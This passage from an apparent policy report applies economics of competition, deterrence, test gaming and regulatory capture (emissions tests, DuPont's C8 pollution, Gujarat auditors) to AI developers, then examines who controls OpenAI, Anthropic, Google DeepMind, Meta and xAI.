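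- Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
- The effect was large for cars built in 2000 or earlier, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and close to zero for newer ones.
- It was about four times as strong for new garages, which needed to win customers, as for established ones.
- It disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

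This is strong evidence that competition caused some of the cheating, though probably not most of it. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older kind of test, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. One more nearby rival adds little by comparison. But a garage with no rival within 0.2 miles may have a rival half a mile away, so the study does not show how a true monopoly would behave.

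Car manufacturers may also respond to competition by cheating. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared emissions on the road with emissions standards and found more cheating where manufacturers faced fiercer competition.

### What customers notice

Competition often improves quality. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that supermarkets and car dealers with more competitors keep more goods in stock, and that competition makes delivery more punctual. A shopper who finds an empty shelf can go elsewhere, so the supermarket has a reason to fill it. The evidence on stock is mixed, however, as studies of factories and some other retailers found that those with more competitors keep less.

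The New York garages were also responding to what their customers wanted. Drivers could easily see whether they had passed, but the extra pollution harmed other people. Credit ratings have the same problem, because bond issuers pay for the ratings that investors rely on. When a third major agency entered the market, ratings went up and became less informative.

Competition tends to raise a standard if customers can tell whether a seller meets it and would suffer if the seller did not. If they cannot tell, a seller can save money by lowering the standard without losing customers. If the harm falls on others, customers may even prefer the seller who lowers it. Regulators, courts or the press can change this by making bad conduct visible and expensive.

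Both conditions plausibly hold when a chatbot gives wrong answers, at least for users who can check them. They mostly fail for the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because customers cannot easily judge how well a developer tested for this, and most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer.

### Escaping competition

Firms would usually rather compete less. In the chatbot example, Alder's monthly profit depends on both prices:

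| | Birch charges $24 | Birch charges $33 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder charges $24 | $648,000 | $810,000 |
| Alder charges $33 | $486,000 | $729,000 |

In any single month, each company earns more by charging $24, whatever the other does. But Alder and Birch compete every month. If both are charging $33 and Alder undercuts Birch, Alder gains $81,000 in the first month. If Birch then drops to $24 for good, Alder loses $81,000 in every later month compared with keeping the price high. Collusion can therefore last if both companies care enough about the future and can quickly see what the other charges. It is harder with many firms, secret discounts or a few very large orders. When firms compete in several markets, one that undercuts its rivals in one market may face retaliation in all of them. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies conditions under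 which collusion is easier for such firms.

Most countries ban agreements to fix prices, and the same laws may limit what AI developers can agree about safety. Firms sometimes keep prices high without an agreement, by raising their own and waiting for others to follow. The electricity generator Drax tried this and failed, but Doraszelski and colleagues cite evidence that the two largest generators in England and Wales had tacitly colluded in the main electricity market in the late 1990s. Pricing software may also learn to collude in this way.

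A merger achieves the same result without requiring the firms to trust each other. Someone who owned both Alder and Birch would charge $33 for each product, which is why competition authorities can block mergers. By Shleifer's reasoning, the extra profit might also make the owner more willing to pay for good conduct, but the owner could just as easily use it for higher dividends or a nicer office.

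Firms can also cooperate through standards bodies, where they agree on technical rules for a whole industry. A shared design for plugs lets every appliance fit every socket, though a company may push for a design that uses its own patents or that is expensive for outsiders to adopt. A common standard can also make it easier for firms to behave well when they compete. If every shoemaker stops employing children at the same time, none loses customers to a cheaper rival. But each could then gain by secretly breaking the rule, so the standard needs inspectors who can catch cheats.

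Finally, a firm can make its product different from its rivals', so that fewer customers leave when it charges more. Drax could do this partly because it had a relatively new power station with accurate controls, which made it attractive to National Grid. An AI developer might try to stand out for safety. This would be profitable if customers wanted safety for themselves and could tell which developer provided it. If customers could judge safety only by advertising, a rival could copy the advertisements without paying for safety tests.

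## How do firms respond to regulators?

A garage that passes polluting cars in emissions tests and a shoemaker who hires children both gain from conduct that their customers don't mind. Governments usually write a rule against such conduct and appoint someone to enforce it, and firms then have to decide how to respond.

Suppose a brewery pours waste into a river, and the government limits how much. The brewery can comply by building a treatment plant, or ignore the limit and risk a fine. It can also treat its waste only on days when inspectors take samples. This is gaming, which means meeting the letter of a test or rule while defeating its purpose. It can lobby for a looser limit, or move to a place that has none. Moving does not help if the rule covers every product sold in a market, wherever it was made, as Europe's emissions standards for cars do. Many firms combine several of these responses.

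### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. A firm that cares only about money will break a rule if

B > p × F

where B is what it gains from the breach, p is the chance that someone catches and punishes it, and F is the penalty, including any business it loses. If the brewery saves $2 million by not treating its waste, and inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it, only a penalty above $20 million will deter it. If the chance falls to 5%, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. What matters is how likely and how large the penalty seems to managers when they decide.

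Limited liability caps the penalties that can be collected from a company at what the company is worth. If a brewery is worth $15 million, for example, raising a fine above that amount won't deter it any further.

The ceiling on what shareholders can lose matters most for disasters. Imagine that an AI developer worth $100 billion could earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model early, with a 2% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, nearly seven times the gain. But even if the courts were certain to hold the company responsible, its shareholders could expect to lose only 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion, so they would still profit on average from the early release.

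Shareholders can lower the ceiling further. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) points out that a company can put off a claim for years and pay out large dividends in the meantime. Sending managers to prison avoids the problem in principle, but prosecutors struggle to prove criminal intent when knowledge is scattered across a large company. Heavier penalties also give a firm more reason to hide what it has done, so p falls as F rises.

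### DuPont and C8

From 1951 to 2013, the American company DuPont made the non-stick coating Teflon with a chemical called PFOA, or C8. Its plant in West Virginia released C8 into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. Lawsuits later made thousands of DuPont's internal documents public, and Shapira and Zingales used them to reconstruct a decision the company made in 1984.

By then, DuPont's scientists knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 the company monitored the babies of seven workers exposed to C8 during pregnancy, and two had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours. In 1984 its staff quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found C8 in it.

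That May, senior DuPont executives met to consider whether to stop using C8, keep using it but install an incinerator to limit the pollution, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, converting all later sums to their value in 1984.

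| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profits that depended on C8 | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the neighbours' health | At least $369 million |
| Legal penalties and settlements | About $100 million |

For society, the incinerator was well worth its cost, which was about a twentieth of the cost of the harm. The estimate of the harm is conservative because it covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people with the most contaminated water and excludes environmental damage.

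DuPont eventually agreed to more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical programmes, but the largest payment, $670 million, came in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted the payments at 9.8% a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984. At that rate, a dollar due in 33 years is worth less than five cents, so the 2017 settlement was worth only about $31 million in 1984, and all the penalties together about $100 million. The incinerator would therefore have saved shareholders money only if the chance of punishment was above about 19%.

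Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought it was so high. Chemical companies at the time routinely kept quiet about risks. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered lighter penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000 of them, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

The case against DuPont also depended on a lot of luck. A farmer whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's own lawyer had written frank emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked C8 to disease. If these four events were independent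 and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Almost any real sequence of events looks improbable if someone describes it in enough detail, and the truth about C8 might have come out another way. An employee of 3M, which supplied the chemical, alerted the regulator to its dangers. The emails and the health study did more to increase what DuPont had to pay than to expose the pollution. Still, the evidence on late reports suggests that a company in DuPont's position had little to fear.

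The 19% figure leaves out reputational damage, which was probably small for the people involved. By the time the press took a serious interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. News coverage did not connect the other ten with C8.

The figures show that polluting may have been DuPont's most profitable choice, but they don't prove that anyone there made this calculation. The memo of the 1984 meeting left out key facts about C8 and recorded a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure was not a health hazard. The chief executive and directors seem to have known little about it. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone. To this extent, DuPont resembles NASA before the Challenger launch, where people sincerely held a false belief. But DuPont also had a financial reason not to find out. In 1991, its scientists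 asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

### Gaming the test

American law required DuPont to tell the EPA about any substantial risk from its chemicals. The company reported C8 under several names, which made the reports hard to connect. It had set its own safety guideline for the neighbourhood at one part per billion. When it measured more than that, it raised the guideline to 150. It also switched to an outside laboratory whose readings were half as high.

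Volkswagen gamed its tests more elaborately, with cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an official test. Regulators could therefore learn nothing useful from the results about emissions in ordinary driving. This was illegal, but carmakers have also gamed tests without breaking any explicit rule.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) studies the laboratory test that the European Union used to measure fuel consumption. Before 2007 little depended on the result. The EU then announced limits on carbon emissions, which it calculated from the same test, and a carmaker that left its cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the results. The carmakers funded the facilities that ran the tests, and the rules were loose enough that a firm could take off the wing mirrors, tape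 over the gaps between body panels and over-inflate the tyres.

Reynaert and Sallee collected data on twelve years of fuel purchases by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers to find out how much fuel cars used on the road. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap was fairly stable. It then grew quickly, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models. About 65% of the improvement in fuel economy since the new policies began existed only in the laboratory. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. But that was true throughout the period and cannot easily explain why the gap grew.

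The gap was similar for all carmakers, and competition helps explain why. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the limits roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest. Buyers had little reason to object, because although gaming misled them about their fuel bills, it also made cars cheaper to produce, and in most of the simulations the lower prices were worth more to them than accurate information. Gaming harmed everyone who suffers from climate change.

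Governments also game tests. The EPA measures small particles in the air and penalises counties where levels are too high. To save money, it lets many monitoring stations take a reading only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The difference was more than 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. Stations that took readings every day showed no such pattern, and the pattern disappeared where a one-day-in-six station closed.

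It is hard to explain why the air is cleaner every sixth day, when monitors run, unless people are responding to the schedule. Zou could not identify who was responsible in each county, but local governments seem to have played a part. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less. The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days also tended to be large in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity, so they can choose when to produce.

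Some local authorities may go further and switch pollution monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. These were a small share of the network, so most monitors were apparently not shut down strategically.

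### Auditors whom the plants did not choose

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more heavily polluting plants to have their emissions measured by outside auditors three times a year. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than proper measurements would usually have cost, so some auditors were probably making up their readings. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%.

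In an experiment with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The plants had to use an auditor picked for them at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
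- An independent agency made unannounced visits to check a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, often just under it. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

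The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant received all of them. An AI regulator that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get a much smaller improvement, or none.

### Changing the rules

DuPont had helped to shape the law, so it did not have to rely on gaming. Shapira and Zingales describe how it and other large chemical companies lobbied hard over the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The Act effectively treated chemicals already on the market, including C8, as safe. The EPA could demand tests of them only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and usually only the manufacturer had such evidence.

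In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. Other writers call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Stigler reasoned that a small group with a lot at stake is easier to organise than a large group whose members each have a little at stake.

Suppose a bill would cost the chemical industry $500 million and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. The public would gain twice as much as the industry lost, but few people would spend an afternoon campaigning for $10. If $1 million of lobbying made the bill one percentage point less likely to pass, it would save the industry $5 million on average. A company with half the market would save $2.5 million, so it would come out ahead even if it paid for all the lobbying itself. One of a hundred equal-sized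 companies would save only $50,000, so it would hope that others paid. Concentrated industries should therefore find it easier to lobby than fragmented ones, which is relevant to AI because it has few leading firms.

The example also shows why the effect of lobbying is hard to measure. The industry gets back five times what it spends, but nobody could detect a change of one percentage point from the outcome of a single bill.

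An industry may even welcome strict rules if they fall mainly on newcomers. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was tougher on new chemicals than on old ones, which helped companies whose products were already on sale.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that a claim of capture needs more evidence than an industry liking a rule. Someone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Otherwise they may mistake a regulator that lacks money, staff or information for one that serves the industry.

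The C8 case meets this standard only in part. The public interest was fairly clear, because the incinerator was so cheap compared with the harm, and the companies certainly lobbied. There is less evidence that DuPont captured the officials who enforced the law. The state official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont had hired to carry it out. DuPont also hired two former senior EPA officials to handle communications with regulators. This looks bad, but it does not show that the officials would have acted differently if DuPont had never hired anyone.

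The prospect of a job in industry can even make officials stricter. Shapira and Zingales cite studies in which enforcement staff worked harder to impress future employers. Shapira and Zingales worry more when one company dominates the local job market, as DuPont did, or when a firm hires senior officials for their contacts rather than their technical skill. Whatever influence the chemical industry had in 1976 was not permanent, as Congress changed the law in 2016 to make the EPA assess old chemicals as well as new ones.

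### Escalating enforcement

Regulators can deter many firms on a small budget if they save their harshest penalties for firms that keep offending. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended that regulators start with persuasion and, if a firm does not cooperate, move on to warnings, then fines, and finally revoking its licence. Most firms should then comply early, because they can see what will happen if they don't.

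Suppose a factory can fix a leak for $300,000, and inspectors will find the leak every year until the factory fixes it. At an interest rate of 5%, putting off the repair for a year saves the factory $15,000. If the fine is always $10,000, the factory will pay it every year and never fix the leak. If the fine starts at $10,000 and doubles each year, the factory will pay $10,000 once and then make the repair, because the second fine of $20,000 would be more than it saves by waiting.

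The EPA enforces its air pollution rules with high fines for repeat offenders and a special status, "high priority violator", that brings extra scrutiny. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used data on real plants to estimate a model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. They calculated that if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same amount in fines, the damage from pollution would be 164% higher. To keep the damage the same, it would have to collect 519% more in fines.

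These figures come from a model, so they depend on how well it describes the plants' costs and foresight. But they are large enough to suggest that escalation is a major reason plants comply with these rules, even if the exact numbers are wrong.

Escalation works only if the regulator can see the offences and has time to respond. The EPA could not escalate against DuPont while the agency knew nothing about C8. An AI regulator could use escalating penalties for late reports or incomplete tests, which might happen many times. Such penalties would be little use against a catastrophe, because a single offence might cause one.

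### What makes a rule hard to game

Firms find it easiest to game a rule when they know when and how the regulator will measure them. Volkswagen knew what the official test looked like, and American counties knew the monitoring dates a year ahead. Surprise checks make gaming harder, as they did in Gujarat. Continuous measurement also helps, because it leaves firms no unmonitored days to pollute. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily readings cost about $41,000 a year for each station, compared with $21,000 for readings every sixth day. Using the cheaper schedule at roughly 600 stations therefore saved the country only about $12 million a year.

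Testers may also be lenient with a company that pays them or can replace them. Carmakers funded the facilities that tested their cars, and plants in Gujarat could replace an auditor who reported bad results. An AI developer that selects and pays its own testers gives them the same reason to be lenient. Even outside evaluators working in the developer's offices may hesitate to criticise it if it can send them away.

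A rule that requires precautions is likely to prevent disasters better than a penalty imposed afterwards. The AI developer that stood to gain $3 billion from an early release could expect to lose only $2 billion from the accident. Suppose a regulator instead required a set of safety tests, fined the company $5 billion for skipping them, and had an 80% chance of catching a violation. The expected fine would be $4 billion, so the company would run the tests. The company could easily pay this fine, and the regulator could collect it before anyone was hurt.

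However, the regulator would have to know which tests to require, and firms usually understand their own products much better than regulators do. Scores of people at DuPont knew about the dangers of C8, but none told the regulator. One later explained that he "wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported [his] family". Shapira and Zingales therefore want to pay employees who report serious pollution. The False Claims Act already does this for fraud against the American government, and can give a person who brings a successful case 15% of the penalty.

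A reward might have changed his mind, but it cannot reveal information that nobody in the company has. DuPont's executives avoided learning some facts about C8 by refusing to pay for research, and an AI developer could do the same by not testing a model for a danger it would rather not find. A rule that requires firms to report what they know therefore gives them a reason to learn less, unless another rule requires them to investigate.

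## Who controls the leading AI developers, and what are they trying to do?

Managers are more likely to look for dangers they would rather not find if someone with power over them wants them to. In an ordinary company, shareholders have that power because they elect the directors. At most of the leading AI developers, founders, a nonprofit or a trust hold the decisive votes, so ordinary investors could not win such an election.

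On paper, these people and bodies have power at five leading developers:

| Developer | Who can dismiss its chief executive? | Who can stop a release? | Who gains from growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directors chosen by a nonprofit foundation | Managers, directors and a foundation committee | The foundation, Microsoft, other investors, staff |
| Anthropic | Directors, most of them chosen by a trust | Managers and directors | Founders, staff, Amazon, Google, other shareholders |
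| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive | Managers at DeepMind and Google | Alphabet's shareholders and staff |
| Meta | Directors, whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, other shareholders, staff |
| xAI | Elon Musk, as head of its parent company, SpaceX | Musk | Musk, SpaceX's other shareholders, staff |

### OpenAI's five days without Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI to benefit all humanity. Donors could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 its leaders set up a for-profit arm. The nonprofit's board kept control of this arm. Investors, including Microsoft, accepted a cap on their returns and had no vote on the board.

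On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No shareholder could overrule them. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four had left the board.

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. One of them was the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees were loyal to Altman or distrusted a decision that nobody had explained to them. They also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

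Formal control can still matter when staff and investors oppose the board. The directors had prepared badly, giving the staff almost no reasons and failing to win over Microsoft beforehand. A board that had explained its decision and secured Microsoft's support might have prevailed. Altman also had to return without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024 after a law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required dismissal.

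OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive on a Friday and took him back the next week, which a single far-sighted actor would be unlikely to do. Allison's bargaining model fits these events much better. OpenAI has probably become easier to treat as one actor since then, because several of the people most willing to oppose Altman have left.

### The restructuring and the lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. It also received about a quarter of the shares, worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

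The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had negotiated conditions. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, which is stricter than the usual duty to balance it against shareholders' returns.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they largely supervise themselves. The foundation also owns a quarter of the shares, so it now gains $25 billion whenever OpenAI's value rises by $100 billion. It could do a great deal of good with that money, but its directors may find it harder to stop a profitable release.

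The conditions may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them should the structure get in the way of a stock market listing. He added that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, then left in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had stolen a charity. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to remove both men and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed.

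The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. Musk said he would appeal, and a separate antitrust claim was still open.

The evidence revealed more about the founders' aims than the verdict did. OpenAI's lawyers showed that Musk had agreed in 2018 that the laboratory probably needed large investors. They also argued that he had tried to gain control of the for-profit arm and left when he failed. In their messages, Musk and Zuckerberg discussed a joint bid for OpenAI. Each side chose evidence to suit its case, but the evidence strongly suggests that the founders had been divided over money and control for years before ChatGPT made the company famous.

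### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to oversee their own company. The trust is meant to have five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it has no right to a share of the profits.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, is the prospectus for its stock market listing. It creates five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes:

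| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

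The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' votes normally decide the other three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their four directors would have to vote together against him, and the trustees could replace any who refused. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) adds that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so the trustees could not directly order a delay to a release.

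The trust's designers called it a "modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They let a large enough majority of shareholders override it, and the required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. Under the new share structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi.

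If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei for insisting on releasing a model they thought dangerous, Anthropic's employees might be able to help reverse the decision by voting. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to reverse a similar decision. Anthropic employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most say would be those who plan to give the most money away. Their pledges weaken their financial reason to support a fast release, but not their loyalty to the founders.

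Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The board's membership gives this view some support. Its safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both may be good at supervising managers, but they would have to rely on others to explain a worrying test result.

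### Seven founders and one share

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Popular AI reports that if a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. If every founder votes yes or no, a tie is possible with six founders but not with seven. A tie would give outside investors influence that they normally lack under this structure.

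The Anthropic founders' control ends about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. They say this control protects the mission from market pressure. It certainly protects the company from the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales described, in which a bidder buys out small shareholders and then drops an expensive good practice. A bidder for Anthropic could buy every share on the market and still lose the vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* also contrasts the plan with SpaceX, where Musk alone holds power.

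The same protection would cover bad decisions. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion but made up less than 2% of the company. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, each founder therefore bears less than two cents of every dollar the company gives up. The founders can sacrifice profit at little cost to themselves, whether for an extra month of safety tests or for the satisfaction of building the most powerful model. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times complains that shareholders could do nothing if the founders were not up to the job. He also finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had stopped caring about safety.

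So far Anthropic has been fairly easy to treat as a single actor, since all seven founders are still there after five years and seem to share a view of what the company is for. The trust has not yet openly disagreed with the founders, so outsiders have had no equivalent of OpenAI's November 2023 board dispute from which to learn who would win.

### The purpose and the bills

Anthropic calls its aim of developing AI for humanity's benefit its "Company Purpose". The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the phrase in the prospectus, where Anthropic also warns that it cannot assure investors it will achieve this purpose. Lawyers routinely insert such disclaimers, so this one is weak evidence of insincerity. A bigger problem is that the purpose is too broad to settle many decisions. Employees could cite it to support an early release, arguing that this would speed up medical research, or to support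 a delay.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power are much more specific, but estimates of their total cost depend on what people count. The Los Angeles Times puts the deals Anthropic cannot cancel at roughly $500 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at about $800 billion. The Tech Portal, using an amended prospectus from November, gives $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

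In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, the next year's bills under these contracts would use up all of it. But the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and the listing and a private sale of shares brought in about $105 billion more. It could therefore afford to hold back a model for some months, but not to stop growing for years, because this money would cover only about a quarter of what it has promised to pay. Contracts that managers signed long before anyone had tested a model might therefore lead the company to release it early.

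Amazon and Google have mixed interests in these contracts. Each will receive more than $100 billion for computing, but each also holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Neither has ordinary votes, but Anthropic would find it hard to do without either, so their managers may have more influence than their shares formally give them.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and its existing shareholders sold a record $81.3 billion worth, and the price opened at $111.50. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because of its duty to balance profit against a public purpose. The rise in price gives no sign that investors were alarmed, though nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without that duty.

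Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares. The listing also allowed many more shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance its aims. Previously, only shareholders with 2% of the company, worth about $22 billion at the offer price, could bring such a case. Now $2 million worth of shares is enough, although the courts' deference to directors would still make it hard to win.

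On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would train and release new systems only as fast as it could be sure of their safety, whatever the business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He named no tests or dates that outsiders could use to check whether he had kept this promise, and under the prospectus, slowing down would depend mostly on an industry-wide agreement.

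### Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a legal structure that would make them more independent, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI researchers. The head of the combined unit, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

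Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation, so its directors can spend money on the public's safety only if this also serves shareholders. They can afford to do so, because Google earns enough from advertising to delay an AI model without risking its survival. A younger developer with large bills might not survive such a delay.

Google's history is a reason not to rely on company mottos. Its founders promised not to be evil when they took it public in 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times, American regulators accused it of deceiving users about privacy in 2011 and of another privacy breach in 2012. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. In the second, it paid $22.5 million, which was a record penalty at the time but equal to only about four hours of its revenue.

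Forecasters should usually treat Google, rather than DeepMind, as the actor. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, may want more time to study a model, but other managers decide when it goes into the search engine, and they divide Google's chips among DeepMind, the company's products and outside customers such as Anthropic. In a company this large, budgets and routines may explain a decision better than anyone's stated aims.

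### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the trading platform Webull. The directors could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which now owns xAI and listed its shares in June 2026. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

Founders who control a company can ignore pressure for quick profits, which is the usual defence of giving them extra votes. But they can ignore pressure for more caution just as easily. At Meta's annual meetings, activist shareholders spent years raising concerns about children's safety. The company resisted them, and they lost the votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, The Straits Times reports.

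Meta and xAI come closest to having one decision-maker. This makes them easy to describe as single actors but not necessarily easy to predict, because so much depends on what one person wants. A founder can change course overnight, without the boardroom arguments that often alert outsiders to a change. A founder's interests can also differ from those of his own AI developer. For example, SpaceX's AI business has agreed to sell Anthropic computing power for $120.5 billion, so Musk profits from the growth of a company that xAI is trying to beat.

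### Employees as a check

AI developers depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. If many of them threaten to leave at once, they can defeat a board, as they did at OpenAI to get the chief executive reinstated. But employees who wanted more caution have had less success.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The promise resembles the bargains that Cyert and March described, in which members of a firm trade support for policies they care about. But the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

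Outsiders can learn something from resignations like these, because the people who resign know the company and give up a good job. But the company also loses the people most likely to object next time. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they gained the freedom to run a laboratory their own way, but OpenAI lost several of its most safety-minded staff and gained another competitor.

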